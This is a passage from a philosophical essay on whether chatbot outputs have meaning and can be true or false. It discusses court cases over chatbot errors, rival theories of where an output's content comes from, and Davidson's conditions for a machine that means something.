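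Amazon's excuse seems too easy, though. If a trainee waiter wrongly tells a guest that the soup contains no nuts, the restaurant can't escape blame by saying that he is still learning. Löhr could answer that the guest can also be angry with the waiter, who owed her a true answer, whereas with Alexa there is no such speaker to be angry with. That difference does leave some gaps when nobody can give the listener the kind of apology that a speaker owes, even if a company pays for the damage.

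In the second half of Löhr's dilemma, nobody is accountable for "The sun is shining", so perhaps nobody has asserted it. But Löhr assumes in his own example that the output was mistaken, and it is mistaken because of the weather.

The gap also affects how readers can defend a claim they repeat from a chatbot. In talk slides titled *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, Schlangen (2025) uses Sanford Goldberg's idea of epistemic buck-passing. If a colleague tells you that the bridge is closed and you repeat it, you can refer anyone who challenges you back to her. If you got it from a chatbot that nobody stands behind, you are left "holding the buck" and have to answer the challenge yourself. Schlangen thinks making the chatbot a legal person wouldn't be enough, because legal persons depend on real people such as chief executives, and none seems willing to take responsibility for what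 the chatbot says.

### What the courts decided

Courts have had to decide such questions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), for example, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against a deployer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, the chatbot described a 90-day period for applying after the flight. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied within days. But Air Canada didn't accept applications after travel, and the chatbot had linked to a page that contradicted its answer, as DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* notes.

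The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. According to Mondaq's *Airline Ordered to Compensate a BC Man*, the $650.88 it awarded for negligent misrepresentation was essentially the difference between the two fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's defence, as Khan (2024) reports in *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability*.

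The tribunal was deciding who was answerable for the chatbot's words. It took those words in their ordinary sense, compared them with the airline's policy and found them inaccurate. This assumed that the words could be false, but the tribunal didn't have to defend that assumption. It also didn't have to find that Air Canada had asserted anything in a philosopher's sense, because the fault was carelessness. However, Air Canada owed its duty of care to Moffatt in particular, because of their commercial relationship, so the duty resembles the personal obligation that Löhr thinks companies can't take over.

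The ruling is weaker evidence about language models than people may assume. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. If someone at the airline wrote its replies in advance, they were more like a form letter. It made no difference to the tribunal whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the developer was also the deployer. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint in a lawsuit. According to the summary, the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the complaint made no such accusation. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

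Her first ground was that the output had no defamatory meaning as a matter of law. This is quite different from Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion, though it sounds similar. Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that the test under Georgia law is whether readers could reasonably have understood the statement as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Riehl already knew about the lawsuit and about ChatGPT's mistakes, and within an hour and a half he had established that the summary was wrong. The judge also noted that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him about inaccuracies, according to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) adds that Walters hadn't shown that Riehl believed the output.

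The court thus decided both a question about meaning, in the legal sense, and whether OpenAI was liable. It treated the summary as false, which requires that the words say something about Walters, and it never held that they lacked content. It asked whether a reader in Riehl's position would take the summary as a statement of fact, which is closer to asking whether he would take it as an assertion than whether it had content. The summary would have been just as false if its reader had seen no warnings and known nothing about the lawsuit, though that reader might have had better reason to believe it.

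Walters argued that warnings shouldn't be enough. In his brief, quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who begins "I don't know if this is true or not, but …" The comparison is a good one for the question of content, because the gossip's opening words make her less committed to the story without changing the story.

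Other legal arguments leave open who is speaking. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) describes a motion in which a chatbot company relied on users' constitutional right to receive speech. A court could accept this argument without deciding whether the speech comes from the chatbot or its creators. According to the paper, however, it is unclear how the words could be speech at all if they aren't the chatbot's.

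The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that a model's output can support a defamation claim even without a human speaker. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) reports that he compares it to cases about mistakes in the design or operation of machines, where people could sue although nobody had meant to make the statement. He also relies on an older rule about people who learn that something they have posted online is defamatory and leave it up. Robby Starbuck's 2025 complaint against Meta similarly alleged that the company's Llama model had falsely stated that he took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021 and was arrested, and that Meta had refused to correct the record. On Volokh's approach, a company can become answerable for a statement once somebody has pointed out the error and the company has done nothing, but the statement about Starbuck, if it was false, was already false before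 anyone told Meta.

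## Users and interpreters as the source of content

In Walters's case against OpenAI, much depended on how a reader could reasonably have understood ChatGPT's summary. Readers may also matter to what an output says in the first place, but three different claims about them are easy to confuse:

- Discovery: an output already has a content, and readers find out what it is.
- Endowment: readers' interpretations give an output its content.
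- Pretence: an output has no content, and readers treat it as if it had one.

If the discovery claim is right, an output's content doesn't depend on any reader, and a reader misreads the output whenever she takes it to express a different proposition. If the endowment claim is right, the output's content is fixed by what readers take it to express. If the pretence claim is right, each reader takes the output to express some proposition, but the output has no content.

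Stone and Stojnić accept the discovery claim, as does anyone who thinks that words get their meanings from earlier speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept the pretence claim. Cappelen and Dever come closest to the endowment claim, though they don't let each reader decide what an output means.

### Coherence in the eye of the beholder

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) discuss a passage that GPT-3, an early language model, produced about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary force. The passage names Dmitry Utkin as the group's leader, describes him as a member of the Russian parliament since 2016, follows his career through Chechnya and Abkhazia, and adds that he is "currently living in Moscow". It reads like the work of one well-informed writer. Bender and her co-authors call it only seemingly coherent, because coherence is "in the eye of the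 beholder". Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. People understand one another by recognising each other's beliefs and intentions against a background they share.
2. They use the same abilities on texts by strangers, including writers far away or long ago, and build a partial model of who the writer is.
3. A language model has no communicative intention and no model of the world or of its reader, since its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener.
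4. So the writer whom the reader has in mind doesn't exist, and the reader's sense of having understood is an illusion.

Bender and colleagues describe the meaning that readers find in a text as an illusion, and an illusion of meaning doesn't give the text any meaning. Their view is therefore closer to Hattiangadi and Schoubye's than to the endowment claim, although the phrase "in the eye of the beholder" can suggest that readers create the meaning. The two views differ in that the pretence Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe need not involve a mistake, as an illusion does.

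The argument may also establish less than it seems to, because its conclusion is about implicit meaning, which people convey beyond what their words state. A reader might be wrong to think that somebody had arranged Utkin's career into a story for her, but the sentence about parliament could still have its ordinary meaning. To rule that out, Bender and her co-authors rely on the further claim that the training text gave the model only the forms of words and not their meanings. Mandelkern and Linzen replied to this kind of claim with the example of Luke, who knew nothing about Peano but still referred to him.

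Stone and Stojnić object that this line of thought, taken far enough, would make human meaning depend on the interpreter too. They have in mind cases like the doctor's misdirected text message, in which they think the nurse was mistaken about what the doctor meant but not about what his sentence expressed.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can answer that the nurse misunderstood the doctor. But the second step of the argument about coherence is as true of a stranger's letter as of a chatbot's answer. Readers contribute a great deal in both cases, so their contribution can't show that the chatbot's answer is meaningless. Only the lack of an intention could show that, and anyone who relies on it has to defend the premise that meaning needs an intention.

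### Ersatz meaning

If outputs are meaningless, it needs explaining why nearly everyone finds them easy to understand. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that readers supply an ersatz meaning, that is, a meaning they attribute by pretending that a competent speaker produced the text. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Are there any mammals that can fly?" and it prints, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Their explanation goes like this:

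1. The user treats the text as if a competent speaker of English had written it, one who is rational and wants to help.
2. She considers what such a speaker could have meant. Since the question was about mammals, only the animal would be a relevant answer.
3. She also relies on what she knows about the world. Sports equipment is not a mammal, so on the other reading the sentence would be obviously false and would teach her nothing.
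4. She therefore reads "bat" as the animal and, if she trusts the chatbot on such matters, comes to believe that bats are flying mammals.

Readers do all this automatically, as they do with human speakers. But a human speaker had a particular kind of bat in mind, so the listener can arrive at the interpretation the speaker intended, whereas a chatbot has no intended interpretation for the reader to arrive at. Hattiangadi and Schoubye infer that someone who took the answer to be about sports equipment would not, strictly speaking, have misunderstood it. She would only have chosen a bad interpretation for a person who wants to learn something.

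"Pretence" is an odd word for what most users do. Stone and Stojnić imagine three systems that hold exactly the same conversation with a user, whose experience is the same each time. The first is run by people typing very fast, the second stitches together passages from existing texts, and the third is a neural network like today's chatbots. A company's staff could also take over from its chatbot halfway through a conversation without the customer noticing. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, she would then stop pretending and start understanding without doing anything differently.

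Stone and Stojnić think this counts in favour of a kind of meaning that all three systems share. But people also treat a good forged banknote exactly as they treat a real one, and it is still a forgery. The example shows that pretence can't be something the customer is aware of, but it doesn't show that the text she read before the staff took over had a meaning.

### Learning from text that says nothing

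People learn from chatbots. Stone and Stojnić quote the journalist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two odd days when the usual ones were closed. GPT-5, a model from 2025, gave him almost a dozen options, all real, and he enrolled his children in one. If outputs are meaningless, the list didn't name any camps, yet Klein used it to find one.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this. Klein matched each string with a camp, as he would have if a helpful person had written the list, and the beliefs he formed were true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that he learned from testimony, because testimony requires someone to tell you something. They leave open whether readers who wrongly think a chatbot is asserting things are still justified in relying on it.

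A mistake of that kind doesn't always do harm. A child might think that a woman inside the talking clock tells her the time. If she has used the clock for years without being late for school, it still seems right to say that she knows what time it is. The mistake would matter more if she trusted the clock because the woman sounded honest, since she might then go on trusting it after it broke. Similarly, a user who trusts a chatbot because it sounds sincere is worse off than one who, like Klein, can phone the camps.

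Perhaps, then, reading a chatbot's answer is like reading an instrument. Like a chatbot, a thermometer makes no assertions, but people learn the temperature from it because its reading depends reliably on the temperature. A user can learn from a chatbot in the same way if the strings it prints are usually true when she reads them as English.

A thermometer measures one quantity, so a user can learn fairly well how far to trust it by checking it for a week. A chatbot produces strings on every subject, and a user who gets fifty correct answers about capital cities learns very little about whether its description of her essay is accurate. The thermometer's makers also chose its scale, so its readings can be wrong. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that nobody has similarly fixed what a chatbot's strings mean, and that readers interpret them as English because doing so is useful.

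If users only pretend that a chatbot's outputs have content, we need to explain why the pretence is so useful, since reading the cracks in a pavement as letters would almost never produce truths. Someone who believes in inherited meaning can say that the outputs are English sentences and that training has made the model more likely to produce true ones. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that the training text was meaningful and often true, so a model that reproduces its patterns will print strings that look like true sentences. This reply also explains Klein's success, and it attributes meaning only to what people wrote. The usefulness of chatbots therefore doesn't settle whether their outputs have content, but it does show that the conventions of English are the right ones for reading them, whether readers are discovering content or pretending that it is there.

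### The interpreter's knowledge

Cappelen and Dever give interpreters' knowledge a bigger role. Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter looks for an interpretation on which the speaker is largely right. The philosopher Timothy Williamson revised the principle so that the interpreter looks for one on which the speaker knows as much as possible. Cappelen and Dever adapt Williamson's version. Because a computer program may not know anything, they count the knowledge that interpreters would gain instead. They hold that the right metasemantics, or general theory of what gives a program's outputs their content, is the one that lets interpreters learn the most from those outputs.

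Suppose that a program examines photographs of tomato plants and prints "wilt" beside some of them. Its developers trained it on photographs in which a botanist had marked the plants with a certain fungal disease. In one greenhouse, it prints "wilt" beside 100 plants. Of these, 98 have the disease and 60 are short of water. Consider three theories of what the label means:

- The label stands for what the botanist marked in training. It is then true of 98 plants, and a grower who trusts it learns which of her plants are diseased.
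- The label stands for a lack of water. It is then true of only 60 plants, and the grower would be foolish to rely on it.
- The label stands for whatever makes the program print "wilt". It is then true of all 100 plants, but the grower learns only that the program printed "wilt" beside them, which she can see for herself.

Cappelen and Dever judge a theory by counting knowledge rather than true outputs, so on their view the label is about the disease, and the program was wrong about two plants. If the right theory were instead the one that made the most outputs true, the label would mean whatever makes the program print it, and the program could never make a mistake.

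Cappelen and Dever's principle can give different results in different places, and they accept that a program's setting and planned use affect the verdict. In a second greenhouse, for example, the irrigation might have failed and there might be hardly any fungus. The program prints "wilt" beside 100 plants there too, but 97 of them are dry and only 3 are diseased. If we apply the principle to this greenhouse separately, "wilt" now means that a plant needs water, and the program is doing well. The second grower would probably say instead that she had bought a disease detector and that the drought had made it give false results. To agree with her, one has to count the knowledge of everyone who uses the program, or of the people it was built for. The principle doesn't itself determine which group's knowledge should count.

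Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a similar rule for a different purpose. They prefer the animal reading of "bat" on the principle that, other things being equal, people should choose the interpretation they expect to benefit their own knowledge most. They think the output has no meaning to reveal, so they treat the rule as advice about how to pretend. They say they aren't sure what motivates Cappelen and Dever's stronger claim that the rule helps establish a real content.

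An assumption can be useful without being true. Sailors have long found their position by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, though there is no such sphere. Cappelen and Dever could answer that astronomers can find out where the stars are without asking what helps sailors, whereas it's unclear what a fact about the content of "wilt" would be if it had nothing to do with what people can learn from the label. But the botanist's marks are such a fact, at least in the greenhouse case. If the label is about the disease because of how the developers trained the program, the grower's knowledge is good evidence for that theory of its content, but it doesn't have to be what makes the theory true.

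The two rules also differ in scope. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reader chooses an interpretation for each output separately. If that choice determined content, ambiguous outputs would rarely be false. Cappelen and Dever choose one theory for all of a program's outputs, and that theory can imply that a particular output is false.

### Readers who disagree, misread or never look

The differences between the three claims are clearest in unusual cases. Suppose an office chatbot posts "Wednesday's meeting has moved forward two days" in a shared channel, and the meeting is now on Monday. Ines takes the message to mean Friday and Paul takes it to mean Monday, since English speakers use "forward" in both ways.

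If each reader's interpretation gives the output a content, the output is true for Paul and false for Ines, so they have nothing to disagree about when Ines complains that the chatbot was wrong. If readers only pretend that the output has a content, neither reading is correct, even though Ines missed the meeting because of hers. Those who accept the discovery claim need something other than the two readers to settle which reading is correct. If the software had looked up a calendar entry for Monday and the model was paraphrasing it, the entry may be enough. Otherwise, they may have to concede that the output is ambiguous and, under supervaluation, neither true nor false.

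Misreading is harder for the endowment claim to explain. Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot prints "Do not take these tablets with ibuprofen", and Viktor misses the word "not". If his interpretation fixed the content, the output would have meant that the combination was safe, and he could blame the pharmacy for false and dangerous advice. When he reread it and saw the "not", he would be changing the output's content rather than discovering his mistake. Since he plainly did make a mistake, individual readers don't fix an output's content.

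Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that misreading a chatbot is, strictly speaking, a misunderstanding, but they can still explain what went wrong. Games of pretence have rules. If two children agree that the carpet is the sea, a child who steps on it has got wet in the game, whether or not she noticed. Viktor was supposed to pretend that a competent English speaker had written the sentence, and no such speaker would use "do not" to give permission. This is a good reply, but it brings their view somewhat closer to Stone and Stojnić's. The words on the screen, the rules of English and the earlier conversation now determine a correct interpretation, which Viktor can get wrong and which Stone and Stojnić would call the output's content.

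Some outputs have no readers. Suppose a model monitors a vaccine store and prints "Freezer 6 is at 9 °C", although the freezer has stayed at −20 °C. A second program receives this text and marks the vaccines for disposal, and the software deletes the text before anyone sees it. A milder case is already common. Stone and Stojnić mention that some models write out step-by-step reasoning, which the software then condenses for the user, who may never see the original.

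If only actual readers give outputs their content, the text about the freezer was neither true nor false. On that view, it still caused the loss of the vaccines, but not by getting the temperature wrong. If words keep their meanings through their causal history, as Stone and Stojnić think, the text was false, just as an unopened text message can be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say only that anyone who had read the text in the usual way would have formed a false belief.

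Even if the disposal program counts as the reader, its reaction doesn't explain why the text was about a temperature. Cappelen and Dever allow that machines could interpret one another by principles other than the ones people use, but this program would have reacted the same way if its engineers had used "XQ7" as the signal. The explanation is either what the text means in English or the engineers' decision about what the signal should report.

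Another difficulty is that if a reader's interpretation fixed an output's content, that content could change over time. Words change their meanings; "bully" was once a term of affection. Suppose a historian in 2126 finds GPT-3's passage about Utkin, with the words "currently living in Moscow". If her reading fixed the content, and she took "currently" to mean 2126, the passage would then be false, even if it had been true when GPT-3 produced it. But historians reading old letters take "currently" to refer to the time of writing, and they look up what the other words meant then. A historian who only pretends that the passage had an author would do the same, because she will learn more by imagining an author who lived in 2020 than one who lives in 2126. If the output has a content, the simplest explanation of her practice is that the content has stayed the same.

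### An ideal interpreter

Defenders of the endowment claim could respond by replacing actual readers with an ideal one. An output would then express whatever an attentive reader would understand by it if she were fluent in the language, had followed the whole conversation, and knew when and where the text appeared. She wouldn't miss the "not" as Viktor did. It wouldn't matter that nobody read the text about the freezer, since she would have understood it. She would also read the passage about Utkin in the English of its time.

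But the ideal interpreter must have reasons for interpreting outputs as she does. If she takes the sentence about ibuprofen as a warning because of what "do not" means in English, then the English meaning makes it a warning, and she only recognises this. Similarly, an ideal referee would always call the ball out when it landed outside the line, but it is out because of where it landed. If the interpreter had no such reasons, another ideal interpreter could interpret the same output differently, and we would have no way to choose between them.

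Her fluency raises the same problem. An interpreter fluent in English\*, the imaginary language whose texts look exactly like ours, would read every output differently from one fluent in English. To decide which of them is the ideal interpreter for a chatbot, we must already know which language its outputs are in. The ideal interpreter also wouldn't always resolve an ambiguity. Given only the sentence about Wednesday's meeting, she would know that "forward" has two uses and would ask which one applied.

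The ideal interpreter is still a convenient way to describe what an output says, because she brings together everything relevant to it, but she isn't the source of its content. Davidson, by contrast, thought that being open to interpretation was part of what it is for words to have a meaning. But his interpreter works from what speakers hold true, and doesn't assign a language to marks that have no speaker.

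### Calling a chatbot's claim false

Stone and Stojnić also argue from complaints like Guinzburg's. One of the quotations that ChatGPT wrongly attributed to her was a line about Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". Their argument comes to this:

1. Some criticisms of this kind are correct, because what the chatbot printed is false.
2. Nothing is false unless it has a content.
3. So some of what chatbots print has a content.

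Searching her essay for the phrase would show Guinzburg that it isn't there, but this wouldn't establish an error without some appeal to meaning. Most phrases aren't in her essay, and the output is mistaken only if it presented this one as hers.

Stone and Stojnić add that developers make the same assumption. To measure "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users even when they are wrong, researchers have to compare the user's beliefs with the output's content. Critics who doubt that outputs have meaning also have trouble avoiding the assumption. Bender and colleagues worry about people who deploy a model with "no investment in the truth of the generated text", a worry that makes little sense if the text can't be true.

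Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reject the first premise as it stands. They can say that the criticisms are correct within the pretence, much as it is correct to say that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, not Paris. "False" would then be short for "false on its usual English reading". A researcher who measured sycophancy by comparing the user's beliefs with the usual English reading of the output would get the same results. The argument from criticism therefore shows that people need a shared way of assigning propositions to outputs, but both sides can provide one.

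The argument is stronger against the view that each reader determines the content an output has for her. On that view, ChatGPT's claim to be reading every word would be false for Guinzburg, who took it literally, and perhaps true for a fan who took it as a figure of speech for some kind of automatic processing. Guinzburg and the fan could not then disagree about whether the claim was true, and a developer who wanted to fix the error would first have to establish for which reader the claim was false.

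## What Davidson required of a machine that means something

Readers can call a chatbot's sentence false without supposing that the chatbot means anything by it. In *Turing's Test* (1990), Davidson argued that a computer thinks only if it means something by its answers, and that nobody can tell from typed answers alone whether it does. An interpreter also has to see what in the world causes those answers.

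### Turing's game and Davidson's changes

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. As *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes it, an interrogator in a separate room asks a man and a woman written questions and tries to work out which is the man. In a second version, a computer replaces the man, and the interrogator tries to work out which player is the computer. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30% chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes.

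Davidson thought the prediction was probably right but found the contest distracting. Even a pebble, wired up to give no reply, would get a score, because some interrogators might take it for an especially truculent woman. Tricks can also fool judges for a while. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, recalls a 1991 competition in which a program called PC Therapist convinced five of ten judges that it was human. Its conversation was incoherent, but its designer had given it a whimsical manner. A machine might also think and still be easy to tell from a person. Davidson therefore removed the human competitor and asked the interrogator to decide whether a single object thinks.

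Davidson accepted that the object could hardly give sensible answers in good English by accident, and that knowledge of English and of the world must be responsible. But that knowledge may belong to a programmer who understands English and gave the machine only rules for getting from some words to others. Davidson held that the interrogator would then be right to take the answers as meaningful, though the machine itself wouldn't mean anything by them.

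On Davidson's account, "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can have a meaning, and so be true, even when it comes from a machine that means nothing. He required only that a response with linguistic meaning have "a thoughtful cause". This supports the token reading more than his argument about believers did, because it applies to each response. But it requires only that a thinker be among the causes of the sentence, not that the thinker meant it. No programmer connected a chatbot's words with things, but the people who wrote the training text did, and their knowledge is among the causes of the output. It's uncertain whether Davidson would have accepted them in the programmer's place, because, unlike a programmer, they didn't arrange what the machine would do with their words.

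Davidson's last change to Turing's test was to let the interrogator see the object, because Turing's screen blocks the two ways people normally learn what a speaker means. They either see that the speaker is a person and infer that she learned her words as people usually do, or they watch what causes her to say things.

Davidson didn't think it mattered that engineers had built the object, or what they had made it from. In a companion essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, he wrote that he wouldn't change his mind about Daniel Dennett's mental powers if Dennett turned out to be made of silicon chips. He thought size and shape mattered only if they got in the way of communication.

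### Triangulation

Every response has many causes, so its causes alone don't show what it is about. If a dog walks in and a stranger says a word, the causes include the dog's parents, the dog, the light it reflects and the pattern on the stranger's retinas. Davidson's solution was triangulation, an analogy from surveying. A surveyor who sights a tower from one place knows its direction but not its distance. A second sighting from another known place fixes its position, because the tower is where the two lines cross.

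In the same way, an interpreter who also sees the dog can trace the stranger's response and her own back to the first cause they share. That cause is the dog, because what happens in each person's retina is separate. *Triangulating on thought and norms* adds that in the basic case, each person is also responding to the other's similar response. Davidson's teacher Quine had tied translation to the stimulation of a speaker's senses. Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, explain that Davidson instead tied interpretation to events outside the speaker's body, and triangulation is his reason for choosing those events.

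Triangulation doesn't always pick out a single thing. Two people looking at a banana respond to the banana, but also to its skin and to the side facing them. Davidson accepted that evidence may leave the reference of single words open, and he didn't conclude that nobody thinks. Montminy asks why, in that case, ambiguity in what Robinson, a solitary speaker, means by "banana" should make thought impossible for him, and finds no satisfactory answer. The objection seems right. Triangulation explains well how words used between people come to be about public things, but it doesn't prove that a solitary creature has no thoughts.

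In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig separates this use of triangulation from another, which concerns the idea of objective truth. Suppose that a creature living alone reacts to a fox exactly as it reacts to dogs. It may have made a mistake, or its reaction may simply cover both animals, and nothing in its reactions settles which. If it has a companion who usually reacts the same way but this time reacts differently, each can get the idea that one of them is wrong. Davidson thought that a creature without this idea has no beliefs. Glüer (2009) traces the argument to Davidson's 1982 paper "Rational Animals", which concludes that "rationality is a social trait".

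That is a demanding condition. Samuel Wheeler, whose *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* draws on Davidson, is sure that his Labrador stood beside her food dish to remind him it was suppertime. If he is right, an animal can have purposes, and presumably some beliefs, without any idea of truth. Davidson did recognise a primitive kind of triangulation that requires no thoughts. Two wolves closing in on a deer, each adjusting to the other, would be an example. But neither wolf needs to have the idea that the other is wrong about the deer.

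### Swampman and the need for a history

An interrogator could watch an object name dogs correctly again and again and still not know that it means *dog*. Davidson imagines a computer whose program and sensors make it say "That's a dog" when somebody asks and a dog is in range. He compares it with a person who grew up among "cogs", animals that look exactly like dogs but aren't. When this person first meets a dog and says "That's a dog", he is mistaken, because he learned the word from cogs and, as he uses it, it applies to them. The computer has had no experience of either animal, and Davidson sees no reason to think that it means anything.

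Davidson's best-known example is Swampman, introduced in 1987. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into his exact physical duplicate. Swampman greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write articles on radical interpretation. Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise the friends, since he has never met them, and that he means nothing by "house", since he didn't learn the sound from houses. Davidson added in a note that Swampman needs only time to acquire a history.

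Wheeler applies the example to language models. A "swamp-LLM" that came into being by accident, with no training on anything people wrote, might print exactly what a trained model prints, but he thinks it wouldn't state any truths. In his view, a trained model differs because people wrote its training text intentionally and its developers designed it to use that text.

As with Swampman, what a real model is disposed to print today doesn't fix what its words mean. The two models that printed "Ann Lee was born in 1950" support the same conclusion. But Davidson's verdict on Swampman depends on Swampman having no history at all, so it doesn't carry over to a trained model, which has one. Copying a model's weights to a new computer doesn't create a Swampman either, because the copied weights come from the trained ones and don't match them by chance.

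It is harder to decide whether a history made of text is the right kind. *Representation and Interpretation* contains two versions of the requirement. In the first, a thought about squid must "somehow" trace back causally to squid. A language model's use of the word "squid" meets this version, because it traces back through writers who had seen squid or read about them. A few lines later, Davidson requires a history of causal interactions with objects of the same sorts, and a text-only model has interacted only with words about them.

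Davidson required direct contact with what a thought is about only in the most basic cases, and he allowed that one can know a person through correspondence alone. A woman who has read about squid but never seen one can therefore think about squid, because her words for water, animals and eating rest on experience. A text-only model has no basic cases, which is probably the best Davidsonian reason to deny that it means anything. Mandelkern and Linzen would reply with the example of Izzy, who has known the world only through a screen and still seems to refer to Peano. Someone who accepts Davidson's requirement has to deny that Izzy refers to Peano.

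*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) uses a model of communication that helps show what is missing from text. In this model, context affects what a speaker wants to convey, which words she chooses, and what she leaves unsaid. The listener relies on the same context to work out what she meant. A woman who shouts "Not on the sofa!" needn't mention the dog because everyone in the room can see it, so a transcript of her words would leave the dog out.

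### Evidence for meaning and its existence

Davidson's essay discusses both how an interpreter could find out what a machine means and what it takes for the machine to mean anything. People who cite it to argue that chatbots mean nothing often rely on its claims about the first when they need its claims about the second. Imagine two machines that give identical typed answers about dogs. One has spent years in a house with a dog and a family who corrected its mistakes, and engineers finished the other this morning. On Davidson's view, the older machine may mean *dog* and the new one doesn't, even though typed questions can't distinguish them. So a machine may mean something even if a transcript fails to show that it does.

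The problem of evidence is smaller for today's chatbots than it was for Davidson's computer. He wrote that we have no basis for guessing how a computer acquired its dispositions "unless we are told" or can watch it over time. Developers can tell us, at least in general terms, that they trained a model on text and then on ratings and answer keys. People still dispute whether a chatbot with that history has enough for it to mean something, and talking to the chatbot longer won't settle the dispute.

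Davidson didn't entirely separate the evidence that something thinks from the question of whether it does, however. He also held that an artefact thinks only if a human interpreter could understand its thinking. Swampman is a difficult case for this view. An interpreter who met him the day after the storm would find that his words fitted the world as well as anyone's, yet according to Davidson, he means nothing by them. Davidson can answer that she would change her mind if somebody told her about the lightning. But then her interpretation depends on Swampman's past as well as his present behaviour, and anyone who thinks present behaviour is enough should reject Davidson's verdict.

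*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Davidson's interpreter as restricted to behaviour, whereas David Lewis's can use any physical fact, including a system's inner workings. Davidson doubted that reading a program could reveal what a machine means, because a program specifies which marks lead to which others but not what the marks stand for.

### The brain in the vat

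Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, objects to the step from lacking causal connections to not thinking at all. He reads Davidson as arguing roughly as follows:

1. Having a concept consists in having the right causal connection to things.
2. Turing's machine has no such connections.
3. So it has no concepts.
4. So it doesn't think.

Kuczynski agrees that some thoughts need a causal connection. He imagines Robo-John, an artificial being that answers every question exactly as a man called John would. Robo-John can't mean Plato by "Plato", because nothing connects him with Plato, but Kuczynski denies that this prevents him from thinking. He argues that a brain in a vat that receives the same signals as yours can't think about Socrates either, but it can dream, and dreaming is thinking. It can have the concept of a leg, which only takes knowledge of what legs do, and it would be as good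 at mathematics as you are. Kuczynski thinks a duplicate of Einstein's brain in a vat would surely be intelligent, so if it couldn't grasp any propositions, intelligence would have to be something other than skill with propositions.

The example is persuasive against the first premise, but Kuczynski concedes in a note that Davidson may never explicitly state that view. Davidson has a further argument that doesn't need it. We can learn from a computer that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London at 8.30 on Tuesdays, but according to Davidson the computer doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He holds that to have one belief, it would need a great many others. This argument therefore depends on whether a brain that has lost every thought about water, stars and other people would have enough left to support a belief about legs. Kuczynski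 thinks it would, and Davidson would presumably disagree.

Even if Kuczynski is right, his objection doesn't help much with outputs about particular things. A machine might think, and even prove theorems, while its sentence "Plato was wise" was still about nobody. The scientists who built Robo-John might have known about Plato and passed on that connection, but Kuczynski excludes this by supposing that a sandstorm put Robo-John together instead. That is the possibility that matters most for chatbots, because a chatbot's connection with Plato, if it has one, comes from the kind of human knowledge that the sandstorm removes.

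### Four kinds of system

Davidson gave no checklist, and he thought it unclear how much like a person a machine must be. His two essays do suggest five conditions:

- Shared causes: things that an interpreter can also observe cause the system's responses.
- History: the system acquired those responses through past dealings with such things.
- Triangulation: it responds to other people's responses to the same things, at least in the primitive way that wolves can.
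- Error: it has the idea of being mistaken.
- Network: it has many connected beliefs and desires.

The last two are disputed for every system in the table, which covers the other three.

| System | Met | Not met | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | shared causes and triangulation, for words on the screen | shared causes and triangulation, for everything else | whether text is the right kind of history |
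| Model that takes images | shared causes and triangulation, for pictures | both, for things that no picture shows it | whether pictures of dogs give it a history with dogs |
| Agent that uses tools | shared causes and a short history, for files and web pages | triangulation, when it works alone | whether its training gives it a history with anything else |
| Robot | shared causes and triangulation, for things around it | a history of its own, on its first day | whether it can inherit one from its training |

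A text-only model can't observe what a user means by "these", as *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) points out, because it receives only what the user types. But the user and the model can both respond to the typed words themselves. Suppose a user pastes in a paragraph and the model prints "You have spelled 'separate' with three e's". The user can look at the same word and agree or object, and the model's next answer will depend on which she does. A text-only model therefore comes closer to meeting Davidson's conditions when the subject is spelling than when it is dogs.

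For everything else, Wheeler suggests a substitute in which the interpreter's end of the triangle emerges statistically from the training text, giving the model a "virtual shared world". But triangulation needs two separate views of the same object, and the model's only information about the object comes from other people's reports. The results of other people's triangulation may be enough to settle what the model's words refer to, as defenders of inherited meaning think, without making the model a party to the triangle. Akoğlan likewise concludes that language models challenge Davidson's objections but don't overcome them.

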